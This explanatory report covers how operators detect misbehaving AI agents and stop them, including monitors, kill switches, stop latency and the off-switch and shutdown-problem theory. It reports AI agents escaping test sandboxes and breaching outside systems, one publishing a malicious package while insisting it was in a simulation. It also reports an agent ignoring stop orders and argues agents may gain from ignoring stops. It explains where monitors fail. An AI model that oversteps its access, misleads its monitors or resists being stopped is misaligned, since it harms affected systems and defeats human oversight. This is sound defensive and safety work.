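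## How out-of-character behaviour is detected

Once the records exist, detectors pick out the few sessions that a person should read by comparing what an agent did with some standard. Four common kinds use different information:

| Detector | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | An action or network connection | An alarm if it matches a forbidden pattern |
| Statistical baseline | Counts, such as tool calls an hour or data sent | A score for how unusual the counts are |
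| Model that reads the work | The task, the actions and often the chain of thought | A verdict, usually with a reason |
| Measurement inside the model | Numbers the model computes as it writes | A score for a trait, or for distance from the model's usual character |

### Rules for forbidden actions

Someone writes a rule describing a pattern that should never occur, and a program checks each action against it. The alert that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to see which ones succeed. Few ordinary jobs require a port sweep, so it is a good pattern to write a rule for.

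Some detection rules rely on bait, typically a fake credential that no task requires. Any agent that tries to use it has gone looking for something it wasn't given, so false alarms should be rare. OpenAI is adding such bait, which it calls deception-based tripwires, to its research systems.

Broad rules produce many more false alarms. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. To look for others, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious, so fewer than one match in a million was that serious. Anthropic had deliberately made the search broad, which was practical because a model reviewed the matches.

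Rules miss harm that nobody thought to forbid and harm that results from permitted actions. They also can't show whether an action is part of the agent's job.

### Statistical baselines

A baseline describes how an agent usually behaves. Suppose the invoice agent opens an average of 40 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 10. An hour with 90 is (90 − 40)/10 = 5 standard deviations above the average. The operator might set the alarm at 4, in which case that hour would trigger it. This method doesn't require identifying what the agent is doing, so it can catch behaviour nobody predicted.

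Comparing an agent with its own past behaviour also raises an alarm when the work changes. If an accountant asks the agent to recheck a year of invoices, it may open 400 records an hour, exactly as instructed. A new sub-agent has no record of its own, so the operator can compare it with other agents doing the same job, but that fails if a shared fault has changed them all.

Baselines can also drift. Suppose the detector compares how much data an agent sends each week with the week before, and raises an alarm if the amount rises by 50%. An agent that sends 10% more every week never triggers the alarm, yet after a year it is sending about 140 times as much. A fixed baseline would catch this, but it goes out of date whenever the operator changes the agent's work or the model it runs on.

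A change of model can greatly change which mistakes are normal for a group of agents. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents solve 200 simulated escape rooms. Every step had a known right answer, so a program could label each mistake. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 made errors in 54% of the steps that required them to pick out a clue among distractions, but never chose the wrong puzzle to work on next. Agents running on GPT-5.4 made errors in only 2% of the clue steps, but in 34% of the steps where they chose the next puzzle. An operator who switched from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.4 and kept the old baseline would get many alarms about the choice of puzzle, even though the agents were behaving normally for GPT-5.4.

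Ma and colleagues then tested 25 detectors, including some that used counts such as the number of tokens. The detectors depended heavily on labelled examples of errors. The advantage of having labels was about 1.5 times as large as it is for ordinary tabular data, and performance also varied with the model behind the agents. Labels are easy to produce in an escape room, but in a real company someone has to read the traces to make them, and may have to label new traces after the next model upgrade.

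### A model that reads the work

A language model can compare an agent's actions with its assigned task, so it can detect actions that are permitted but make no sense for that task. If it also reads the agent's chain of thought, it may identify what the agent intends to do before the agent does it.

Anthropic tested two such monitors on the transcripts of three of its incidents. The agents were attempting hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

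One monitor was the classifier from auto mode, a feature of Claude Code that checks proposed actions before they run. The other was an offline monitor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads transcripts afterwards and a second filter reviews what it flags.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the chain of thought |
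| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the offline monitor accepted this. Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about half the actions.

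Removing the chain of thought from the monitor's input isn't a general solution, because the evidence against the internal research model came from its chain of thought. The model eventually noticed that it was harming a real system and wrote this there, but the monitor flagged none of its tool calls or their results. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and investigate an alarm from either, though this would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

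Auto mode did badly on the research model's run, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions said not to block. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which look for hacking of any kind, would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, but probably because the runs' instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably stop a well-behaved run just as quickly, and Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag too much.

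These percentages are hit rates on three known incidents. Without a false-alarm rate, it's hard to know how useful either monitor would be across millions of ordinary sessions.

### Measurements inside the model

As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some character traits correspond to directions in these numbers, so a program can measure a trait without relying on what the model writes about itself.

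Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers collect activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other to get the persona vector, v. To monitor a new answer with activations h, a program multiplies the matching numbers in h and v and adds up the products.

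Suppose a model had only two activations. If sycophantic answers average (3, 1) and other answers average (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). The sycophantic average scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, and the other average scores 2. A new answer with activations (2, 5) scores 4, halfway between them. The arithmetic is the same for real models, which have thousands of activations at each layer.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the idea to a model's character as a whole. The researchers had three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play up to 275 roles. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant character. The resulting direction is the assistant axis. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, proposes monitoring it to detect when a model starts drifting into another character.

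To test whether drift predicts harm, the researchers had a model answer a harmless question in some role and then asked it a harmful one. The further its first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often its second answer was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15–27% of the variation. The link is only moderate partly because the axis measures how far a role is from the assistant, not how harmful the role is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

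There is also evidence that the axis influences behaviour rather than just correlating with it. When the researchers kept activations from dropping below a set point on the axis, harmful answers to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on the tests they used.

The results are less encouraging for monitoring agents at work. Models drifted in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI, but stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code. A coding agent that calmly and methodically broke into another system might therefore score as normal, and an agent asked to write a ghost story might trigger an alert. The tests also used conversations of up to 15 turns rather than long runs with tools. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't see its activations.

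Such measurements may still help when the chain of thought is misleading. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found weak internal evidence that the model's written statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 sessions, and in 10 of them an agent does something seriously wrong. A monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It finds 9 of the 10 bad sessions and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

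If b is the share of sessions that are bad, h the share of bad sessions the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless sessions it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is hb/(hb + f(1 − b)). Catching more bad sessions hardly changes this figure. A monitor that caught all 10 bad sessions would still be right in only 9% of its alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise the figure to 47%.

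Published tests can hide the problem because they contain so many bad cases. Errors made up about 20% of the actions that Ma and colleagues used to compare detectors. With that share, a detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct actions is right in about 82% of its alarms. Among the 100,000 sessions, a detector with the same two rates would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real.

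A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of actions, and each session has 200 actions, then about 18% of harmless sessions will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999^200, assuming false alarms are independent). Out of 100,000 harmless sessions, that is about 18,000, compared with 100 if the 0.1% rate applied to sessions.

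A second check can help a great deal. Suppose it looks only at the 109 flagged sessions and confirms 90% of the real cases. What happens to the false alarms depends on how different its errors are from the first monitor's:

| Second check | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Wrongly confirms 0.1% of false alarms | 8.1 | 0.1 | 99% |
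| Wrongly confirms 10% | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Wrongly confirms 80% | 8.1 | 80 | 9% |

The 99% figure holds only if the second check is as accurate on flagged sessions as the first monitor was on all sessions. That is unlikely, because the flagged sessions are the ones that look suspicious. If both checks use the same model and read the same transcript, the second will often repeat the first's mistakes, and the result may be closer to the last row. A better second check uses different evidence, such as a network log or a phone call to the person who assigned the task.

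The second check can't recover the session that the first monitor missed, and it misses another 0.9 on average. An operator who worries more about missed cases could run two monitors on every session and investigate an alarm from either. If their errors were independent, they would catch 9.9 of the 10 bad sessions and raise about 200 false alarms. If they missed the same sessions, the second monitor would catch nothing more. A second monitor that read Mythos 5's chain of thought might well have accepted the story about a simulation too.

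Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged flawed training environments, some of which stayed in use because reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. A reviewer who has seen eleven false alarms for every real one can easily make this mistake.

### When each agent looks normal

Group-level detection looks for patterns that appear only when a program counts across agents. Suppose an alarm goes off when an agent opens more than 25 customer records in a day. If 500 agents open 20 different records each, they read 10,000 records without setting off the alarm. To notice this, the operator has to add up the records by database instead of by agent.

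The timing of agents' actions can show that they are acting together. If 1,000 agents each contact a server about once a day at random moments, the server should receive an average of about 0.7 contacts a minute. Fifty in one minute would practically never happen by chance, so something must have made the agents act together. The cause may be harmless, such as a shared timer or an outage after which the agents all retry.

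New links in the interaction graph are another sign. A program can compare today's graph with last week's and report any system that many agents have suddenly begun to use. One agent writing to a package server might look like a minor oddity, but 53 agents used OpenAI's package server in the first three hours of the main message board, and that should have stood out in a count.

A program can also look for the same request from many agents. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then groups messages with similar embeddings. If 40 agents each ask a different employee for the same password, their messages form a tight cluster even if the wording varies. Agents with the same job also send similar messages, so the operator needs to know how large clusters normally are.

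Graph-based detectors use both what agents write and which agents communicate with each other. The one in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) learns from groups of agents that have not been attacked. It then scores each agent in an attacked group using all the agents' answers and the links between them. If an agent scores high, the system cuts the links to and from that agent and leaves the others connected.

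*SAIGuard* (2026) compares its method with six others. One of them, G-Safeguard, learns from labelled examples. Several are older, general-purpose methods that the researchers adapted to agents. For example, DOMINANT tries to reconstruct the graph of agents and flags those it reconstructs badly, while PREM flags agents that don't resemble their neighbours.

Comparing agents with their neighbours makes sense when only a few agents are malicious, but it could backfire once bad behaviour has spread. Nearly all the established agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack, so a detector that looked for outliers might have flagged the few that didn't.

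Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors, including graph-based ones, on errors that arose naturally rather than on planted attacks. The hardest errors to detect included those in long chains of reasoning and those that led to a series of later errors. Operators most need to find the first error in such a series, such as the policy agent's wrong answer about the contracts. Checking only the outcome would also miss some errors, because 8–30% of failed steps, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents solved anyway.

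The escape rooms are a limited test of group-level detection. The agents had fixed roles and followed a set workflow, so nothing in the test resembled hundreds of agents finding each other on a server and inventing their own way to communicate.

### Monitors in use

Since the July incident, OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training runs and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to clear an alert, so agents could continue for about an hour after detection if everything works, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

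OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. How much that would have prevented depends on when OpenAI considers the breach to have begun. An agent found the Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, and agents first extracted internal data at 04:38 the next morning. If OpenAI counts from that extraction, the page would have come before anyone had the credentials. If it counts from 16:07 on 11 July, when agents could first run commands on Hugging Face's servers, the page might have come up to six hours after the credentials were on the message board.

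The claim is plausible, given how open the agents' chains of thought were. But OpenAI made it about an incident it had already studied in detail, and gave no false-alarm rate. The alert of 27 June also showed that a page doesn't by itself stop the agents.

Anthropic has built a classifier that watches for agents probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents, but it built them after those incidents, so it was testing them on cases it already knew about.

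Anthropic has also reported misses. It generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A review that began on 23 July found three of the incidents, the earliest from April, and Anthropic did not find the fourth, from January, until August.

A detector can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, a gap in classifiers for chemical and biological risks lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. A lack of alarms can mean either that the agents are behaving well or that the detector is broken, so operators have to test their detectors with planted cases. OpenAI is adding automated probes that do this regularly.

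## How a stop works and how it reaches every agent

An alarm is useful only if someone can then stop the agents that triggered it. Suppose a company uses agents to move customer records from an old database to a new one. An orchestrator divides the records among 20 sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts five helpers, which copy records and then delete the originals. Several helpers start deleting records before they have been copied. One of these helpers has also started a script that deletes records in batches without further decisions from a model.

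### Where a stop can act

The operator can intervene at six layers. The speeds below are rough expectations, not measurements.

| Layer | What halts | How fast | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The agent's next decision | At its next request, usually within seconds | Scripts, tool calls already sent, agents that use another model service |
| Harness or process | The agent's loop | Seconds | Sub-agents and scripts with their own processes, or a new copy if something restarts the harness |
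| Tool gateway | Actions that pass through the gateway | At the next tool call | The model's reasoning, and tools that bypass the gateway |
| Credentials | Access to services that check them | At once if the service checks a central list, otherwise when they expire | Work that needs no credential, or that uses another one |
| Network | Contact with other machines | Seconds | Programs on the same machine, and jobs already handed to other services |
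| Machine | Everything on it | Seconds to cut the power, minutes to shut down in order | Agents and jobs on other machines |

The script is the hardest part of this example to stop. It doesn't need a model, so it keeps deleting when the model service refuses the helper's requests. It runs in its own process, so it can continue after the harness ends. The tool gateway allowed the command that started the script but doesn't monitor what the script does next. Revoking the database credential may work, but many databases check a password only when a program connects, so the operator may also have to close the open connection. Blocking the network between the script and the database would stop new deletions, but not a long job that the database has already accepted.

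A tool gateway also allows a partial stop. If an organisation suspects an agent is misusing its tools, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises disabling the tools or switching to read-only ones. With read-only tools, the helpers could report how far they had got without deleting anything more. But Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that read-only access can still let an agent leak private data, and that fetching a web page can trigger an action on the site, such as a password reset.

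Shutting down machines is the least selective way to stop an agent. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells a kill switch, claims that tearing down the system an agent runs on takes several minutes and also stops every healthy agent on that system. A-Team Insight notes that shutting down a data centre may stop a local workload while a distributed application keeps running elsewhere. None of the six layers gives an operator control over a copy of the model that someone else runs.

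### Cutting the link to the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants operators to be able to "'pull the plug' and halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately", Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It warns that this may take more than stopping the agent's process, so operators should also be able to quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs the model.

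Restricting the network limits what scripts and agents can reach. Cutting off access to the model stops agents from making new decisions. This works even when an agent's harness is running on a machine the operator has lost control of, provided the agent still depends on the operator's model service. If the agent holds a credential for another company's model, the operator has to block that route too.

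How easily an operator can cut the link depends on where the model runs. Heaton lists the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. An agent can reach the whole internet at level 1, an approved list of destinations at level 2, and only the model's own service at level 3. At level 4 it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox. Blocking a single connection isolates an agent at level 3. Level 4 prevents harm better, but it leaves no outside connection to cut, so the operator needs a separate way to halt the model inside the sandbox.

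Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises organisations, where they can, to separate the agents, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model. An operator can then cut off the model without relying on a machine that an agent may have taken over.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had to act at several layers when agents in its own tests took unauthorised actions on the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the affected environments. Later the same day, it disabled access to the models for all users. This last step was the broadest, and presumably also interrupted people whose work was unrelated to the incident.

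### From one request to a whole company

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch is meant to stop a single request, a session, an agent instance, or an entire company account. In the example, the operator could refuse one deletion, end one conversation, halt one agent, or halt every agent the company runs, including those that answer customers.

None of these scopes fits an orchestrator and the 120 agents below it. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a setup with a field for a list of agents to block, but each entry must match an agent's identifier exactly. An operator who has all 121 identifiers could paste them in. If the sub-agents and helpers all use the orchestrator's identity, a single entry blocks them all, but the operator can no longer halt one helper alone. The available scopes therefore depend on how identities were assigned, long before any incident.

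According to MuleSoft's documentation, the block works only at model proxies (gateways that pass agents' requests to a model) where the operator has installed the kill-switch policy, and only on gateways that customers manage themselves. MuleSoft's announcement, by contrast, describes a block at every model proxy. A person also has to review the flagged agent and confirm the quarantine. An agent that can reach a model by another route keeps working, and so would the deletion script. MuleSoft calls the quarantine instant but gives no measured time.

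CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch stops an agent from executing, prevents it from relaunching on a machine or group of machines, and bars it from the customer's network, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. An authorised administrator has to trigger it. At launch, it stops execution at a gateway, and CrowdStrike promises that it will "soon" do so on the machine itself. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* says that much of the wider product's near-term value also depends on features that CrowdStrike hasn't shipped.

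A group of machines is a useful scope for a stop if only one job runs on them. If the 121 agents share the machines with agents from other departments, the stop halts those agents too, and it misses any helper that runs elsewhere.

### Why stopping the orchestrator leaves the others running

A sub-agent receives its task, and usually its own credential, when it starts, and it may not need the orchestrator again until it has a result to report. If the operator halts only the orchestrator, the sub-agents and their helpers keep running. The operator may also see less of their activity, because the orchestrator is no longer collecting their reports.

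Suppose each of the 121 agents takes six actions a minute. With the orchestrator halted, the other 120 still take 720 actions a minute together. If every action needs a credential and nobody renews credentials after the orchestrator stops, the agents continue until their credentials expire. If they received their credentials at evenly spaced times, the average credential has half its life left when the orchestrator stops.

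| Credential lifetime | Average time left | Further actions, on average | Further actions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 720 × 30 = 21,600 | 43,200 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 720 × 2.5 = 1,800 | 3,600 |

The maximum applies if every agent has just received a new credential. If the agents can renew their own credentials, there is no maximum, so the service that issues credentials must check at each renewal that the agent's task and the agent that started it are both still authorised.

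Short-lived credentials limit the damage after an incomplete stop. But 1,800 unwanted actions can still destroy a lot of records, so the operator also needs ways to reach the other 120 agents directly.

### Reaching every agent

Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to do the same. Each sub-agent would then signal its own sub-agents. This suits an orderly shutdown, but an orchestrator can't send the signal if it has crashed or the operator has killed its process.

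Missed signals also add up from level to level. If each signal has a 90% chance of arriving, two of the 20 sub-agents miss it on average. Their ten helpers never receive one, and nine of the other 90 helpers miss theirs. The 21 agents still running take 126 actions a minute in total. With 5-minute credentials, they would take about 315 more actions on average before the credentials expire, and with 60-minute credentials about 3,800.

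If the platform keeps a register of running agents, a stop doesn't have to depend on the orchestrator. Whenever the platform starts an agent, it records the agent's parent, machine, model and credentials in the register. A program outside the agents' control can then look up every agent below the orchestrator and halt each one directly. An operator can also use the register to stop all the agents that run on one model. OpenAI had no easy way to do this in July, when it took until the 29th to find the last version of its research model.

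The register is useful only for the agents it lists. The platform can enforce registration by refusing a credential to any agent without an entry, but employees may also run agents on their own laptops that the platform never started. CrowdStrike sells software that searches Windows and macOS computers for approved and unapproved agents. Such a search can find agents missing from the register.

The operator also has to block restarts before halting any agents. Many systems automatically restart a program when it fails, and a sub-agent may treat a halted helper as a failed one and start another. Suppose the operator halts one of 100 helpers each second and the sub-agents replace each one after ten seconds. About ten helpers are missing at any moment, and the other 90 keep working no matter how long the operator continues. A better order is to refuse all new starts, then either halt the orchestrator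 and sub-agents before the helpers or halt all of them at once.

All these methods require a message to arrive, but an expiring permission to run does not. The harness may continue only while it holds a permission that an outside service renews every few minutes. If the renewal doesn't come, the machine ends the process. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. The operator stops an agent by no longer renewing its permission, which works even if the agent's machine has lost contact with the operator.

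Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler version in which an agent shuts down after a fixed time. An eight-hour job needs a limit of at least eight hours, so an abandoned agent could run for most of a working day. A renewable five-minute permission allows the same job but stops an abandoned agent within five minutes.

With 30,000 agents, the renewal service must handle 100 renewals a second if each permission lasts 5 minutes, and 3,000 a second if it lasts 10 seconds. If the service is down for longer than a permission lasts, every agent halts, even if nothing is wrong. Running several copies of the service makes that less likely, but an order to stop renewing then has to reach every copy. The deletion script would also keep running after the agent halted, unless the machine stopped everything the agent had started.

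### The four parts of stop latency

In the record-moving example, the stop might go like this:

| Time | Event | Part of the latency that ends |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A helper deletes the first uncopied record | |
| 09:12 | A monitor raises an alarm | Detection, 12 minutes |
| 09:30 | The person on call orders a stop | Decision, 18 minutes |
| 09:31 | The last agent halts | Propagation, 1 minute |
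| 09:45 | The database finishes the last batch of deletions | Actions already under way, 14 minutes |

Together, the 121 agents take 726 actions a minute, or about 22,500 before the last one halts. Cutting the decision time from 18 minutes to three would prevent about 10,900 of these actions, compared with about 700 for cutting propagation from a minute to a second. No agent is involved in the last 14 minutes, but the batch job may delete more records than the helpers did.

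Detection can take much longer than 12 minutes, or never happen. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight consistently.

The decision is often the easiest part to shorten, because the operator can choose in advance who may order a stop and which alarms justify one. OpenAI has a 30-minute limit for clearing an alert, and Axios reports that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". TechRadar mentions a Trust3 AI product that can already trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. An automatic stop removes the wait, but it also acts on false alarms, so it makes most sense as a pause that a person then confirms or lifts. The NCSC's simpler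 suggestion, according to Turner, is that organisations could begin by running autonomous agents only in office hours, when more people are there to respond.

The time it takes to stop every agent depends on whether they are stopped one at a time. If each stop takes two seconds, halting 121 agents in sequence takes about four minutes, and halting 30,000 takes nearly 17 hours. A single rule at a shared layer, such as the model service, can cut them all off at about the same time. Reid and colleagues add that withdrawing a permission must interrupt an agent's current task as well as block its next one.

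Halting an agent doesn't cancel work it has already handed to other services, such as a database job, a scheduled email or an order to a supplier. The operator therefore needs a separate list of the services that accepted work from the agents and how to cancel it in each one.

An operator can measure all of this before an incident. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, which checks that agents told to stop have lost access to systems and have stopped acting. The drill has to involve agents that are working as a team. The company could start all 121 record-moving agents on test data, plant a script like the one in the example, and order a stop. It would then watch the database for longer than a credential lasts, because an agent that looks halted may only be waiting for a reply.

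### When a stop does harm

Suppose a helper deletes a customer's original record and then writes the copy to the new database. A stop between the two steps loses the record. If the helper writes the copy first, checks it, and deletes the original last, a stop at any point leaves at least one good record. The worst result is a duplicate, which someone can remove later.

In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without further damage. In this example, the old database keeps serving customers until a person has checked the new one, so the company can halt the move at any time and still do business. For some work, halting the agents is not enough to reach a safe state. If agents adjust the cooling in a warehouse full of vaccines, halting them could spoil the stock. The stop has to switch the cooling to a fixed temperature setting under a simple controller, or hand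 the controls to a person.

A database transaction applies a group of changes together or not at all, so if an agent stops halfway, the database discards the unfinished group. Steps that involve different companies have no such protection. For example, an agent booking a trip may be stopped after it charges a card but before it reserves the flight. Each such step needs a reversal step, such as a refund. The harness should also record each step, with a reference number, before taking it. Without that record, nobody knows after a stop whether the charge went through, and a second attempt might charge the customer twice.

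The stop can hinder the reversal. If the operator has revoked all the agents' credentials, the agents can't issue the refunds, and it would be unwise to let them if they caused the problem. A person, or a separate program with its own credentials, has to issue the refunds instead.

Reid and colleagues note that an organisation can't reverse an action alone once it has made a commitment to another organisation. Reversing it then depends on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the law, all of which are far slower than agents. Reid and colleagues suggest agreeing on cancellation periods for valuable commitments. A company can create a similar period for its own agents by delaying what they send. If it holds their outgoing email for 20 minutes, then at 09:30 in the example it could still cancel any email they wrote after 09:10.

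A soft stop lets an agent finish its current step before halting, which avoids some half-finished work, while a hard stop cuts it off at once. MuleSoft advises customers to decide beforehand what each should mean for their critical agents. For the helpers, a soft stop might allow ten seconds to finish copying a record but forbid any new deletion. A hard stop should follow automatically after the ten seconds, in case an agent is stuck or doesn't comply.

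Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence, because ending a process or wiping a machine can erase what was in its memory. OpenAI lost the original messages from the first message board when it replaced the package server on 6 July. Securight's unsigned guide, *Incident Response for Agents*, recommends collecting all the records within 30 minutes, because agents overwrite their working context and systems delete temporary logs. After cutting an agent's access to the model and the network, an operator can often leave its process frozen, copy its memory and files, and then end the process. That takes longer, so it suits agents that can do no more harm while frozen.

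The last risk comes from restarting the agent. MuleSoft promises that a single command returns an agent to the exact state it held before the stop, "without manual data repair". This is convenient after a false alarm, but if the agent had read planted instructions, the restored state includes them and the agent may resume following them.

Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks, so an operator can return the agents to the last state known to be good. If the system saves one every ten minutes and the helpers first read the faulty instruction at 08:55, the operator has to go back to the checkpoint from 08:50, even though the first wrong deletion came at 09:00. A checkpoint restores the agents but not the database, where people may have recovered or moved records in the meantime. The agents must therefore reread the database before they resume, or they could delete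 records that someone has just put back.

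## Whether agents obey a stop

A kill switch works whether or not an agent cooperates, but soft stops and recursive shutdowns rely on cooperation, as does an employee who notices something odd and types "stop".

The America First Policy Institute describes how an agent began to delete the entire inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Many attempts to stop it failed, and she says she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down. In a case like this, the agent may have read the order to stop and carried on, or the harness may have passed the order to the model too late. Better software can fix late delivery, but disobedience is harder to fix. It matters even with a good kill switch, because an agent with enough access could interfere with the switch before anyone uses it.

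### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, an agent is considering an action but isn't sure how much a person would value the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the agent gains 4 over acting at once by leaving the switch alone.

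If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 as long as e is below 40%. A more confident agent has less reason to wait:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
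| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, an agent should wait for a person's decision only if the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the agent should not wait. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

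The result depends on several assumptions. The agent has to aim at whatever the person values and treat the person's decision as evidence of what that is. An agent with the fixed goal of moving all the records to a new database would learn nothing useful from that decision, and being switched off would only keep it from finishing. The model also covers a single decision, and assumes that the agent loses nothing by waiting and has no other way to learn what the person wants. If it had another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

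Designers can't solve this by making an agent extremely unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

The assumption that the person usually judges well is doubtful for a large population. In the earlier example of 100,000 monitored sessions, only about 8% of alarms were real. Suppose every alarm triggers an automatic stop, and an agent knows this. If carrying on gains 10 when the alarm is false and loses 10 when it is real, the agent would expect to gain 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 8.4 by ignoring the stop. It would have a reason to obey only if the harm from ignoring a real alarm were more than 11.5 times the benefit from ignoring a false one. Operators also need agents to obey mistaken stops, and the incentive in this game is not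 enough to ensure that.

The philosopher Thornley set out a stricter requirement in 2024. An agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved that this is difficult under six assumptions, as Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Under those assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the outcome it expects if someone does will try to cause it.

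The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it interfered with the button, so it doesn't cover an agent that strongly prefers not to interfere. Thorstad also separates what an agent wants in general from what it wants once someone has made a request. For example, his dog would like to eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Neither the game nor the theorem predicts what a language model will do, since developers don't build these models to maximise an explicit measure of value, but they do show what a developer would have to get right.

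### What agents learn from interruptions

A stop can also affect how an agent behaves later, if the agent is still learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. If interruptions reduce its rewards, it may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling its stop button.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods without this problem. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

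Suppose a cleaning robot's best action in a certain room is worth 10, but its operator often presses the stop button there and makes it stand still, which is worth 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values entering the room by the best action available there, so its estimate stays at 10 despite the interruptions. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes, so each interruption pulls its estimate towards 0 and the robot learns to stay out of the room. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible as well.

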